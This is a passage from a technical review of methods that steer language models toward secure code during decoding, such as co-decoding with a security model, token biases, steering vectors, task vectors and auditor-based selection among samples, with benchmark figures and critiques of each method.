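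MuCoLa can't follow a gradient through whole tokens, so it represents each one by its embedding, the list of numbers the model uses for it. In each round, it shifts all the embeddings in the direction that lowers the energy, adds random noise and moves each one to the nearest real token. If a program still breaks a condition, the weight on that condition grows. Fu and colleagues allowed up to 500 rounds.

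To calculate fᵢ, MuCoLa compares the phrase with the tokens at every position and picks one position at random, with closer matches more likely to be picked. The gradient then moves the tokens there towards the phrase. Because the position is chosen at random, the method can try different places for a bounds check.

MuCoLa worked poorly for code. It requires a model that uses the same embeddings for input and output, so Fu and colleagues could test it only on StarCoder2-3B. Only 46.1% of the programs worked, compared with 70.8% for constrained beam sampling. 39.6% were both working and secure, about the same as with unconstrained nucleus sampling.

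Fu and colleagues give three reasons why MuCoLa works poorly on code. Conditions for code contain more tokens than the single keywords typical of earlier text experiments. The method has trouble distinguishing similar punctuation, such as `[` and `(`, and confusing them can break a program. Position also matters more in code, where checking a pointer after using it is useless. These results are only weak evidence against whole-program methods in general, because the conditions were just phrases. MuCoLa worked on a complete draft but never tested whether the check protected anything.

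### Diffusion models

Livshits (2026) argues in *LLMs + Security = Trouble* that whole-program generation is the more promising direction. Tests and AI reviewers can check only part of what a program might do, and an attacker with a stronger model can check more. Livshits therefore wants hard limits on what a model can write, such as requiring a bounds check for array accesses. These limits would be easier to enforce if the model drafted the whole program at once. Livshits adds that most security fixes are small and local, so a decoder could apply them within one function or loop.

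The paper reports no experiment. Its claim about local fixes is plausible for the examples it names, such as buffer overruns and path traversal, but less convincing for missing authorization, where the right check depends on who should have access. The fixes Melo and colleagues studied also added more than a line or two on average, although a few large rewrites could have raised that average.

Shao and colleagues ran their experiment on Dream-Coder-7B, a diffusion model that starts with a sequence of blanks and fills in tokens over 256 steps, in any order. Normally, a token stays fixed once the model has filled it in. Their method runs a static analyser on the draft seven times during generation. The analyser treats the remaining blanks as placeholder names and looks for paths that take untrusted input to a dangerous call without a cleaning step.

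If the draft contains a dangerous call, the method turns that part back into blanks. If a check is missing, it inserts new blanks, often just before the dangerous call, so the model has room to write the check. It also adds a hint about the fix to a reserved part of the prompt. The model then fills in the blanks during its remaining steps.

The table shows the share of programs that passed both functional and security tests. LLMSecEval+ is a set of 150 prompts with tests.

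| Method | CWEval | LLMSecEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| Dream-Coder-7B | 12.0% | 14.7% |
| Dream-Coder-7B with the analyser | 34.3% | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, left to right | 21.3% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, second attempt after feedback | 39.8% | 26.0% |

The gains are large, and the analyser made generation only 2% to 6% slower. A typical correction on CWEval changed 12 tokens, compared with 113 in DeepSeek-Coder's second attempt. But the left-to-right model with a second attempt still did better on both benchmarks, so the experiment is stronger evidence for checking drafts inside a diffusion model than for choosing a diffusion model for security.

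The choice of analyser made a big difference. Shao and colleagues built theirs to handle unfinished code, using existing rules from CodeQL, Semgrep and Bandit. When they used Bandit or Semgrep directly on LLMSecEval+, the success rate rose only to 17.3%, and CodeQL was too slow to finish. A draft of the whole program therefore doesn't remove the partial-program problem, because the draft still has gaps that the analyser must handle.

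Half of the improvement on CWEval came from its 25 Python prompts, where successes rose from 6 to 18. On the 20 C prompts, successes rose from zero to one, even though missing bounds checks matter most in C. The share of programs passing the functional tests also rose, from 26.9% to 39.8%, although the analyser looks only for security problems. The hints may have helped the model in other ways, but Shao and colleagues report no test of the hints alone.

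The method also does not impose the hard limits that Livshits wants. It blanks out suspicious code but does not restrict what the model writes in its place, and 58% of the programs on CWEval still failed the security tests.

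## Steering each token with a second, security-trained model

Constraints help only where someone has written the right condition. A model trained on real security fixes can instead guide the choice of every token, without a list of required and banned phrases. In co-decoding, a large main model and a small security model receive the same unfinished program, and a rule determines which model supplies the next token.

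### How CoSec combines two models

Li, Yan and colleagues, in *CoSec* (2024), introduced this method for secure code. In each family of models, they turned the smallest member into the security model, so CodeGen-350M steered versions of CodeGen with up to 6.1 billion parameters. They trained it on 710 pairs of functions from before and after a security fix, using the loss

L = −Σᵢ mᵢ log S(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) + Σᵢ (1 − mᵢ) KLᵢ

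Here S is the security model's probability, and mᵢ is 1 for a token that the fix changed and 0 for any other. KLᵢ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the security model's predictions at position i and those of an unmodified model. The first sum is ordinary maximum-likelihood training on the changed tokens alone. The secure version is always the more common one in that small dataset, so training on likelihood now favours secure code. The second sum keeps the model's other predictions close to what they were.

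At each step of decoding, the security model draws a token x̃ from its own distribution. The decoder accepts this token if

a < min(1, B(x̃) / S(x̃))

where B is the main model's probability and a is a fixed threshold, usually 0.3. Otherwise the decoder discards the token and draws one from the main model. Since a is below 1, the test is simply whether B(x̃) is more than 0.3 times S(x̃).

Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoGATE* that the rule is closely related to speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens and a larger one checks them. Speculative decoding is meant to save time, and its output is supposed to match what the large model would have written. Its test therefore favours the large model's choices, which is a problem when the large model is the one that needs correcting.

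### What the acceptance rule lets through

When the security model gives a secure token a probability of 0.9, the decoder accepts the token only if the main model gives it more than 0.27. The decoder therefore rejects the secure token in the cases where the main model most strongly favours an insecure one. When the security model spreads its probability over many tokens and draws one to which it gave only 0.01, the decoder accepts that token if the main model gives it more than 0.003.

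Li and colleagues describe the test as a check that the security model's confidence is high enough relative to the main model's, but in their formula a higher S makes acceptance harder.

The YAML example shows how abrupt the effect can be. The main model assigns probabilities of 0.70 to `load` and 0.25 to `safe`, and the table shows what the decoder writes with each of three invented security models.

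| Security model: `safe` | Security model: `load` | Output: `safe` | Output: `load` |
|---|---|---|---|
| (main model alone) | | 25% | 70% |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 50% | 45% |
| 0.80 | 0.15 | 80% | 15% |
| 0.90 | 0.07 | 22.5% | 70% |

As long as the decoder accepts `safe`, a better security model gives safer output. But for the last security model, the ratio is 0.25/0.90 = 0.28, below the threshold, so the decoder rejects every `safe` that model proposes and draws again from the main model. It still accepts the occasional `load`, so the output is slightly less secure than that of the main model alone.

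The cut-off is B/a, which is 83% in this example. When the main model gives a secure option a probability of only 4%, the cut-off is 13%, so no security model could make that option common.

Temperature makes the rule stricter if the software applies it before the comparison, because a low temperature shrinks the main model's minority options. With two options and a security model that is certain of the secure one, the main model's original probability for the secure option has to exceed these values:

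| Temperature of the main model | a = 0.3 | a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 30% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 34% | 15% |
| 0.6 | 38% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 42% | 29% |
| 0.1 | 48% | 45% |

At a temperature of 0.1, co-decoding can change the choice only when the main model is almost evenly split.

### What CoSec achieved

Li and colleagues used the security rate from the SVEN study. At a temperature of 0.4, CoSec raised this rate from 56.0% to 66.1% for CodeGen-2.7B and from 71.7% to 74.9% for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. It also helped with some weaknesses that were absent from the training pairs. On deserialization tasks, the type that includes the YAML call, CodeGen-2.7B's rate rose from 39% to 62%, but on file permissions it fell from 70% to 48%.

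They used a separate benchmark, HumanEval, to measure whether the code worked. The share of problems solved at the first attempt fell for five of the six models, for example from 43.7% to 38.5% for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. They acknowledge that measuring security and function separately is a weakness of the study.

Raising the threshold a from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered the security rate from 75.9% to 60.4% for CodeGen-2.7B and from 76.8% to 62.1% for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, but more programs worked. DeepSeek-Coder's 62.1% is below the 71.7% it scored without steering. This could be because the rule, with a at 0.9, rejects nearly every token that the security model favours more than the main model does, and accepts the ones the security model favours less. But that can't be the complete explanation, because the other two models in this test stayed above their unsteered rates.

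Two later studies evaluated CoSec on function and security together and found almost no benefit. Wang, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors*, measured secure-pass@1 on six models. CoSec raised it by 2 to 3 points on four of them and lowered it by 3 and 5 points on the other two, so the average rose only from 61.6% to 61.9%. Huang and colleagues, whose DeepGuard paper shares three authors with CoSec, found gains of 1 to 2 points on three models and losses of about 6.5 points on two. Both studies sampled at a temperature of 0.1, where the acceptance rule gives the security model very little influence, so their results may understate CoSec's benefit at higher temperatures.

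### CoGate and the unsure security model

CoSec+, the 2025 successor, keeps the acceptance rule and improves the security model. Before security training, this small model learns from the main model's output so that its proposals are more likely to work.

Hu and colleagues argue that the rule itself is at fault and prove two propositions about it. The first is that, for a fixed B(x̃), lowering S(x̃) never makes acceptance harder, so the decoder most readily accepts the proposals in which the security model has the least confidence.

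The second proposition concerns a security model that has no idea what comes next and spreads its probability evenly over all V tokens in the vocabulary. Every proposal then has S = 1/V, and the decoder accepts it whenever B exceeds a/V. The chance of accepting one is

p = (number of tokens with B > a/V) / V

and nothing in this formula depends on security. With 50,000 tokens and a = 0.3, the bar is 0.000006. If the main model is sure of itself and only ten tokens clear the bar, the decoder accepts a random token 0.02% of the time. If the main model is also unsure and 20,000 tokens clear it, the decoder accepts one 40% of the time.

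Real models are rarely that bad, but milder versions of the problem could still break programs. In the earlier estimate, a program has 200 positions where only one token is right, and the main model has a 0.1% chance of error at each. If the security model is three times as likely to make the same errors, they pass the test because 1/3 is more than 0.3, and the share of programs without an error falls from 82% to 55%.

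CoGate adds a condition before the ratio test. The decoder measures the security model's confidence c and considers its proposal only if c exceeds a threshold τ. Otherwise it draws from the main model. Hu and colleagues tried two measures of confidence:

c = the highest probability that S gives to any token

c = 1 − H(S) / log V

where H is the entropy. The gates differ more than these formulas suggest. At τ = 0.6, the first gate closes on a security model that splits its probability 55/45 between a secure and an insecure call, although its preference would be useful. The entropy gate is much looser. If V is a full vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it stays open even when the security model is spread evenly over 75 tokens.

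They tested CoGate at a temperature of 0.6 on CWEval, whose weakness types were mostly rare or absent in the security model's training data. The table shows results for the entropy gate. The last three columns give secure-pass@10, which they call Func-Sec@10.

| Model | One program: alone | CoSec+ | CoGate | Ten programs: alone | CoSec+ | CoGate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-2.7B | 7.9% | 9.8% | 10.9% | 27.5% | 30.8% | 33.1% |
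| CodeGen-6.1B | 10.5% | 11.2% | 12.6% | 34.6% | 36.8% | 44.4% |
| StarCoder-1B | 8.1% | 10.0% | 11.1% | 27.9% | 31.0% | 33.3% |
| StarCoder-7B | 10.9% | 12.7% | 13.1% | 29.6% | 32.8% | 35.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 9.2% | 11.0% | 12.4% | 30.2% | 33.4% | 36.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 13.6% | 16.4% | 19.8% | 41.0% | 44.2% | 56.8% |

The paper's headline gain of 12.6 points is the ten-program result for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B. If a user accepts the first program, that model gains 3.4 points over CoSec+, and the average gain is 1.5 points. The improvement is consistent, but the comparison somewhat favours CoGate because Hu and colleagues tuned τ for each model family to maximise the CWEval score on a development set and left CoSec+ at its default threshold.

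On weakness types that the security model had seen in training, StarCoder-7B's security rate was 82.6% with the entropy gate, 77.2% with CoSec+ and 70.8% alone. StarCoder-1B's rate was lower with the entropy gate (37.7%) than with CoSec+ (56.4%).

Part of the gain on CWEval may come from CoGate producing more working programs. On all six models, CoGate also solved more HumanEval problems within ten attempts than CoSec+ did, and those problems don't test security. Reporting the share of working programs on CWEval would have shown whether this explains part of the gain.

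To find a good threshold τ, Hu and colleagues stopped StarCoder-7B partway through programs and let it continue 25 times under each condition. In one condition, a confident security model could intervene at that point, and in another the decoder had to use the main model's preferred token. Intervening helped most with τ between 0.5 and 0.7. With τ at 0.1 it did more harm than good, and above 0.9 the security model almost never intervened. The harm at low thresholds fits their theory but is hard to reconcile with the table, where CoSec+, which has no threshold, does better than StarCoder-7B alone.

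The temperature results support their diagnosis more clearly. Averaged over the six models, CoGate's ten-program lead over CoSec+ grew from 1.7 points at a temperature of 0.4 to 8.4 points at 1.0, while CoSec+'s lead over the main model alone shrank from 4.3 points to 0.4. A higher temperature flattens the security model's distribution, so CoSec+ accepts more noise, which CoGate's gate blocks. The ratio test is stricter at low temperatures, which would have weakened CoSec+ there instead, so noise was probably the larger problem in this range.

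The gate helps only when the security model is unsure. When the model is confident, its tokens still have to pass the same ratio test, so CoGate rejects everything that CoSec+ would have rejected at that step. With τ = 0.6, the highest-probability gate opens only when the security model's first choice has an S above 0.6, and the main model must then give that token at least 18% for it to be accepted. In the last row of the YAML table, the gate opens but the decoder still rejects `safe`.

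Lowering a when the security model is confident would address this. With a = 0.1, the secure token in that row would pass easily, and the gate might keep out the noise that a low threshold otherwise lets in. Hu and colleagues kept a at 0.3 throughout, so nobody knows yet how well a lower value works with the gate.

### DeepGuard's fixed token scores

A decoder can also shift the main model's scores directly, without a second model. DeepGuard, whose best results came at a temperature of 0.1, keeps one security score for every token in the vocabulary. During training, a token's score rises by a fixed step when the token appears in a secure example and falls when it appears in a vulnerable one, within limits of −1 and 1. Before generation starts, a small network reads the main model's internal state on the prompt and rates how secure the prompt looks, from 0 to 1. The decoder then adds this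 bias to the logit of token v at every step:

b(v) = (1 − prompt rating) × score(v) / (largest absolute score)

The scores make some sense. `subprocess` scores 0.75 and `os` scores −0.45, which discourages `os.system`, a common route to command injection. `format` has the lowest score, −1, because programmers often use it to paste user input into queries. `if`, `return` and `NULL` are at or near the top, presumably because security fixes so often add checks. This lets DeepGuard encourage checks that would otherwise be missing, even though no single point in generation determines whether a check is left out. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the original model used newly allocated memory without checking that the allocation had succeeded, and DeepGuard added the check.

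But the scores don't depend on context. `format` gets the same penalty in a harmless status message as in a database query. The score of −0.33 for `fake` looks like an accident of the training examples.

The bias is also too small to reverse a strong preference. Two tokens' biases can differ by at most 2, so at a temperature of 1 they can change the tokens' odds by a factor of at most e², about 7.4. An insecure token favoured 96% to 4%, or 24 to 1, would still be more likely than the secure one.

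At a temperature of 0.1, small differences in log-odds matter much more. Suppose `safe` has a score of 1, `load` has a score of −1, and the prompt rating is 0.4. The bias then shifts the log-odds towards `safe` by 1.2 nats, slightly more than `load`'s lead of 1.03. If the software adds the bias before it applies the temperature, the decoder writes `safe` about 85% of the time instead of almost never. With a prompt rating of 0.5, `load` would still be slightly ahead.

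Huang and colleagues removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. These are the results for Seed-Coder-8B:

| Version | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84.9% | 61.8% | 73% |
| Security training, no bias | 84.8% | 61.5% | 73% |
| Bias with a fixed strength | 82.6% | 66.9% | 81% |
| Bias with random token scores | 70.2% | 61.1% | 87% |
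| Full DeepGuard | 86.6% | 80.7% | 93% |

Without the bias, the trained model did no better than the original, so the whole improvement depends on changing the scores during decoding, which is surprising for a method that also retrains the model. The random scores contain no information about security and broke many programs, but the share of working programs that were secure still rose from 73% to 87%. With so few scenarios, changing the model's usual choice in two or three of them can look like a security gain.

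The bias makes ordinary code worse. On HumanEval, it lowered the share of problems solved at the first attempt by 5 to 8 percentage points in all three trained models tested. Users can switch the bias off for work that carries no security risk, but someone has to decide which work qualifies.

DeepGuard rates the prompt only once, so it can't react to a risk that appears later in the program. Repeating the rating every 64 tokens increased generation time by 39%, and repeating it at every token made generation about 35 times slower. Huang and colleagues report only the timings, so it is unclear whether more frequent ratings would improve security.

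### Steering inside the model

SCoDE, another 2026 method, adjusts the scores according to context. Wang and colleagues describe it as a security steering matrix, trained at the layer that turns the model's last internal state into token scores and applied through contrastive decoding. Contrastive decoding in general computes two sets of scores for the same text and moves further along the difference between them:

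new score(v) = plain score(v) + α × (steered score(v) − plain score(v))

If the plain scores put `load` ahead of `safe` by 1.03 nats and the steered scores put it ahead by only 0.50, setting α = 3 makes `safe` the more likely choice by 0.56 nats. This general formula has no equivalent of CoSec's veto, so a large enough α can overcome a strong preference for the insecure token, but a large α also magnifies any mistake in the steered scores.

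In Wang and colleagues' tests, SCoDE raised secure-pass@1 by 7 to 10 points on three models and lowered it by 1 to 4 points on the other three. The share of working programs fell for all six models, including a drop of 18 points for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B.

Other methods intervene earlier in the computation. In *Many Repairs, One Direction*, Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues (2026) developed CrypSteer for cryptographic code. It adds one fixed vector to the model's internal activations while the model generates code. To find the vector, they compared activations on 48,000 pairs of programs that differ only in one cryptographic choice, such as whether to use SHA-256 or SHA-1. The differences in activations were similar across programming languages for the same mistake (average cosine similarities of 0.61 to 0.69) and mostly unrelated for different mistakes (0.10 to 0.13).

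A single shared vector pointed in the right direction for 89% to 98% of the fixes not used to build it. Adding it during generation raised the rate of secure choices by 5 to 15 percentage points across five models. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* similarly uses the model's internal signals to adjust its token probabilities.

### What a second model costs

Co-decoding runs two models for every token. Li and colleagues reported that this added 2% to 27% to generation time. Later measurements are much higher. Wang and colleagues found that CoSec took 1.9 to 2.2 times as long as the main model alone, and Huang and colleagues found that it took 1.3 to 2.3 times as long. DeepGuard added 5% to 15% in Wang and colleagues' comparison, and SCoDE added 4% to 33%.

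Adding a small security model can double the time it takes to generate code, because a much smaller model isn't proportionally faster. In the same comparison, the 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder took 0.40 seconds to write 20 tokens, and the 6.7-billion-parameter version took 0.53 seconds. Running the two models one after the other would take 0.93 seconds, and CoSec took 1.17 seconds.

The two models also need the same tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, because the rule compares the probabilities they assign to the same token. In practice, the security model is usually a small model from the main model's family. It can then steer every larger model in that family.

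CoSec's decoder needs the main model's probability for the proposed token at every step, and it must be able to insert that token into the text. Many hosted models don't provide those probabilities, and their developers rarely release a smaller model from the same family to train. This makes CoSec hard to use with models that customers can reach only through an API, although Li and colleagues present it as suitable for them because it leaves the main model's parameters unchanged. DeepGuard and CrypSteer need the model's internal states, which are even harder to get. All of these methods are therefore mainly for open-weight models, whose users could change the weights instead.

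### Changing the weights once

Wang and colleagues argue for doing exactly that. They fine-tune one copy of a model to prefer secure code and another to prefer vulnerable code, using the same 803 pairs of programs as DeepGuard. Subtracting the original weights from each copy gives two "task vectors", which record what the fine-tuning changed. The final model is

W = W_original + (W_secure − W_original) − 1.5 × (W_vulnerable − W_original)

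and it generates code in the ordinary way, with no extra work during decoding.

Subtracting the vulnerable vector works only if it differs enough from the secure one. With standard fine-tuning, the two vectors pointed in similar directions, probably because both copies had mostly learned to write code in the style of the training examples. Wang and colleagues therefore used a method that focuses on the tokens where the secure and vulnerable versions differ. For the Qwen and DeepSeek models, the vectors then pointed in largely opposite directions. Leaving out the vulnerable vector lowered the final scores by 4 to 20 points.

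The table compares secure-pass@1 on 17 scenarios whose weakness types appear in the training data. SafeCoder is an earlier fine-tuning method that uses more than 34,000 examples.

| Model | Original | CoSec | SCoDE | DeepGuard | SafeCoder | Task vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 66.5% | 63.5% | 76.5% | 80.5% | 77.9% | 90.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 60.0% | 62.2% | 70.1% | 73.4% | 75.3% | 96.0% |
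| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 57.6% | 59.8% | 64.2% | 69.6% | 69.4% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 66.1% | 61.4% | 61.9% | 68.7% | 79.3% | 68.2% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 61.2% | 63.3% | 59.8% | 59.5% | 64.5% | 74.8% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 58.2% | 60.9% | 57.2% | 67.8% | 68.0% | 70.6% |

Task vectors rank first on five of the six models. Training them took 0.7 to 1.8 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 for CoSec's security model and 7 to 17 for SafeCoder. Anyone who generates a lot of code would soon make up the extra hour or so of training compared with CoSec.

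These results are probably a little too favourable. Wang and colleagues chose the factor of 1.5 because it gave the best average on these same 17 scenarios, and each scenario is worth 6 points. The baselines are also uncertain. On the four models that both groups tested, Wang and colleagues' figures for DeepGuard are within 2 points of those published by Huang and colleagues, but the figures for SafeCoder differ by 8 to 25 points, with the lower ones in the DeepGuard paper.

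Twelve further scenarios cover weakness types that were missing from the 803 pairs, and were not used to choose the factor. The original models averaged 51.6% on these scenarios, compared with 53.8% for CoSec and 70.7% for task vectors. SCoDE and DeepGuard fell below the original models, to 47.5% and 43.4%, mainly because fewer of their programs worked. The DeepGuard paper presents its results on unfamiliar weaknesses as a success, but it measured security only among working programs. SafeCoder had the highest average, 73.6%, although its training data included some of these weakness types.

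Anyone who can change a model's weights therefore has good reason to try fine-tuning before co-decoding. Co-decoding still makes the most sense for an organisation that runs several sizes of one model family and wants to update a single small security model when new weaknesses appear. It would need to test the combination at the temperature it uses, since the acceptance rule may leave the security model almost no influence at the low temperatures that many coding tools use.

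## Drawing several programs and keeping the most secure

Users of a hosted model often can't see its token probabilities or change its temperature, but they can send the same prompt several times. They can then discard the programs that fail their unit tests and keep whichever of the rest looks most secure. This works with any model whose answers vary, as long as at least one of the programs is secure and the user can recognise it.

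### What more samples can add

If a model writes secure code 30% of the time on every task, and its samples are independent, the chance that five samples include at least one secure program is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. A model that always writes secure code on 30% of tasks and never on the other 70% has the same average rate, but it produces a secure program for only 30% of tasks, no matter how many samples we draw.

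If p is the chance of a secure program on a particular task, k samples include at least one for a share of tasks equal to

average over tasks of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For a fixed average p, any variation between tasks lowers this share. With an average of 30%, the share for five samples is therefore 83% at best and 30% at worst.

Temperature strongly affects the chance that at least one sample contains the secure choice. The table shows this chance for the earlier two-option decision point, where the secure token has probability 0.3 at T = 1.

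| Temperature | 1 sample | 5 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 1.4% | 7% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 15.5% | 57% | 97% |
| 0.8 | 25.7% | 77% | 99.7% |
| 1.0 | 30% | 83% | 99.9% |

Twenty samples at a temperature of 0.2 are about as useful as one sample at 0.8. The table does not account for broken programs, which become more common as the temperature rises, but unit tests can remove most of those. Someone who selects among several programs can therefore use a somewhat higher temperature than someone who accepts the first one.

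### Insecure programs come in groups

In the SPLASH experiments, Rahman and colleagues collected 63,684 programs from 12 models on 899 tasks, mostly in Python, each with functional and security tests. Every model wrote three programs per task at a temperature of 0.2 and three at 0.8. Among the 11 open-weight models, 24% to 60% of each model's working programs were insecure. On a smaller set of 80 tasks, the rate was 6% for Claude Opus 5 and 8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

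The results are much closer to the all-or-nothing case. For 86% of the insecure working programs, every other program that the same model wrote for the same task at the same temperature was also insecure. The task explained 57% of the variance in whether a working program was insecure, and the model explained 6%. This suggests that a different model would often produce the same flaw.

The 86% is less dramatic than it sounds, because each program had at most two siblings, and at temperature 0.2 many siblings were probably near copies. Still, about 37% of all working programs were insecure, so if these were spread at random, two siblings would both be insecure only 14% of the time. The task's share of the variance may also be somewhat inflated, because some security tests check a limit that the prompt never mentions, and most programs will fail such a test whichever model wrote them.

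*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) provides figures for calculating the most that selection could achieve. Five models each wrote five programs for each of the 119 CWEval tasks. The "perfect pick" column shows the share of tasks for which at least one of the five programs both worked and was secure. The last column shows what that share would be if every task had the same success rate and the samples were independent.

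| Model | One program | Perfect pick from five | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 48.6% | 65.5% | 96% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 49.9% | 63.9% | 97% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 53.6% | 75.6% | 98% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 54.6% | 64.7% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 81.2% | 87.4% | over 99.9% |

For 42 of the 119 tasks, Qwen3-Coder-30B wrote no program that was both working and secure. On the other 77, about 84% of its programs were both, so there was usually little need to choose among them.

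Coding agents can be even more consistent. Al Mamun and Uddin ran the agent Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 five times on each of 48 tasks, and asked it to verify that its code compiled and behaved as specified. A single run produced working and secure code 86.7% of the time, and always picking the best of the five runs would have raised this only to 87.5%. For the other six tasks, the code was insecure in all five runs.

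### Why the model's own confidence is a weak guide

If the token probabilities are available, the simplest choice is the program with the lowest perplexity, the one the model was most confident about. In Rahman and colleagues' tests, this picked a secure program about 65% of the time, against 54% for a random pick, counting only pools of candidates that contained both a secure and an insecure working program. The model therefore has a slight tendency to give secure code a higher probability per token.

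A model's confidence isn't a dependable guide to which program is secure. In the breakdown by model, picking the program the model was most confident in averaged 60%, against 53% for a random pick. Confidence was a useful guide for Granite-3.3-8B (67% against 50%) but almost useless for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B (52% against 51%). On a separate sample of 148 tasks, picking by confidence did no better than chance.

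These pools also leave out the cases that matter most for the frequency argument. If a model is much more likely to write the insecure version, all its samples will probably be insecure, so the pool contains no secure program to choose and is excluded from the comparison. The 65% therefore applies to tasks on which the model writes both versions fairly often.

Rahman and colleagues also prove that, on average, the information a statement's tokens carry about whether the program is secure cannot exceed the total entropy of the model's predictions while writing them. When the model is confident, that entropy is low, so a token that appears in nearly every program can't help much to separate secure programs from insecure ones. Suppose a model writes `load` with probability 0.99 and one alternative with probability 0.01. The entropy is 0.056 nats. If half the programs are secure, determining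 whether one is secure takes 0.69 nats of information, and the token provides at most about 8% of that on average.

They add that the bound does not apply to a second model that reads the finished code. That is true in the sense that such a reviewer can flag `load` as dangerous without comparing samples. But if all five candidates contain the same dangerous call, no reviewer can pick one without it.

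### Audit pressure

The SPLASH method uses a second model, the auditor, to compare candidates. It needs the auditor's token probabilities but not the writing model's, so it can check code from a hosted model. It works as follows:

1. The software removes all comments from a candidate program, so that a comment such as "prevent path traversal" can't mislead the auditor.
2. It gives the auditor the task and the program, with an instruction to review the code for vulnerabilities as an attacker would and to output it unchanged if nothing needs fixing.
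3. Instead of letting the auditor write a reply, it feeds in the same program as the reply and records the probability of each token.
4. It repeats this with an instruction to review the code for readability and style.
5. For each token t, it subtracts one log-probability from the other:

dₜ = log P(token t | style review) − log P(token t | security review)

A positive difference, called audit pressure in the paper, means the auditor is less likely to copy the token when instructed to look for security problems. The subtraction cancels tokens the auditor would change under either instruction, such as an awkward variable name. The software sets negative differences to zero and adds up the rest within each statement. A program's score is the highest of these totals, and the software keeps the candidate with the lowest score.

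Summing the differences over the whole program would bring back the length problem in Melo and colleagues' summed scores, because small random differences accumulate with every token.

In one of the paper's examples, a program passes a user's arithmetic expression to `eval`, which can run any Python code. The token after `eval` in the program has a probability of 51% in the style review and less than 1% in the security review, where the auditor gave more probability to a safer way of parsing the input. That token alone adds more than 3.9 nats to the difference between the two reviews. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, which wrote the program, was least certain about a different line.

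The method can also detect a missing check. Consider a function that should only read files inside one folder:

```python
path = os.path.join(folder, name)
return open(path).read()
```

Suppose, with invented numbers, that `return` has a probability of 0.90 in the style review but only 0.10 in the security review, where the auditor expects an `if` that checks the path. The log probabilities differ by ln(0.90/0.10), or 2.2 nats, at the `return` line, where the check should have come first. If another candidate contains the check, `return` is about equally probable in both reviews and the difference is close to zero. An omitted check has no token to score, so it is detected through the lower probability of the token written in its place.

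Because each statement has its own score, a human reviewer can also use the scores to decide where to look. The highest-scoring statement was the vulnerable one in 58% of 4,091 insecure programs, compared with 9% when statements were ordered at random. However, the researchers could include only flaws that a static analyser had located, and analysers often miss absent checks, so the 58% is weaker evidence that the scores locate missing checks than that they locate dangerous calls.

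### How often it picked the secure program

The main comparison used the 11 open-weight models, with up to six candidates per task. It included only pools that still had candidates to choose between after the unit tests.

| Way of choosing | Secure picks |
|---|---|
| Audit pressure, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B as auditor | 74.3% |
| The same auditor, asked whether the code is vulnerable | 74.2% |
| Audit pressure, writing model as its own auditor | 67.5% |
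| Writing model's most confident program | 64.7% |
| Fewest relevant static analyser findings | 55.7% |
| Random | 54.0% |

Surprisingly, the method in the second row, which asks the auditor for a yes or no and ranks the programs by the probability of "Yes", worked as well as comparing two reviews token by token. It also needs one pass over the program instead of two. It is enough for choosing a program, but audit pressure is worth the extra pass when someone also wants to know which line to check.

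The auditor needs to be a capable model. When Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B audited its own code, it picked a secure program only 50% of the time, while the larger auditor picked one 84% of the time from the same pools. DeepSeek-Coder-33B did nearly as well auditing its own code (74%) as with the separate auditor (77%).

Temperature made almost no difference to the auditor's advantage over a random pick, which was 21.3 points at 0.2 and 21.6 at 0.8. On tasks not used to design the method, the advantage was 19.9 points. However, these figures cover only pools that gave the auditor a choice, and a higher temperature should produce more such pools.

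Pool size also mattered little. With one secure and one insecure candidate, audit pressure picked the secure one 73.2% of the time, barely less often than with six candidates. A larger pool gives the selector more secure programs to choose from, but also more insecure ones it might choose by mistake. In pools with just one insecure candidate, the pick was secure 86% of the time. The main benefit of a larger pool is that it is more likely to contain a secure program.

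The overall gain is limited because few pools offer a choice. The breakdown by model covers 1,305 pools with a choice, out of 9,889 combinations of 11 models and 899 tasks. That is 13% of pools if each combination had one pool, or 7% if each temperature had its own, which seems to fit the other figures better. An advantage of 21.6 points in 7% to 13% of pools raises the overall share of programs that are both working and secure by only about 1 to 3 points.

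### Other models as judges

A frontier model can also act as the judge. Rahman and colleagues compared audit pressure with GPT-5.6 Sol on the sample of 148 tasks. Audit pressure picked a secure program in 77% of pools (95% interval 69% to 83%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 68% (63% to 74%). The intervals overlap, and only 120 pools offered a choice.

The comparison may also understate GPT-5.6 Sol's ability. It had to name the vulnerable lines in each program separately, and that output can't rank two programs when it flags no lines in either. The smaller auditor's yes-or-no answer came with a probability, which can rank them. GPT-5.6 Sol was better at finding the flaw, naming the vulnerable statement in 70% of insecure programs against 54% for audit pressure. So the result doesn't show that a 32-billion-parameter model has learned more about security than GPT-5.6 Sol.

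Showing a judge two candidates side by side might work better. In Damie and colleagues' selection test, GPT-5.4 was asked to choose the more secure of two versions and did so in 87% of C and C++ pairs and 85% of Java pairs. But one version in each pair was a fix of the other, whereas two programs written by a model can differ in many ways unrelated to security.

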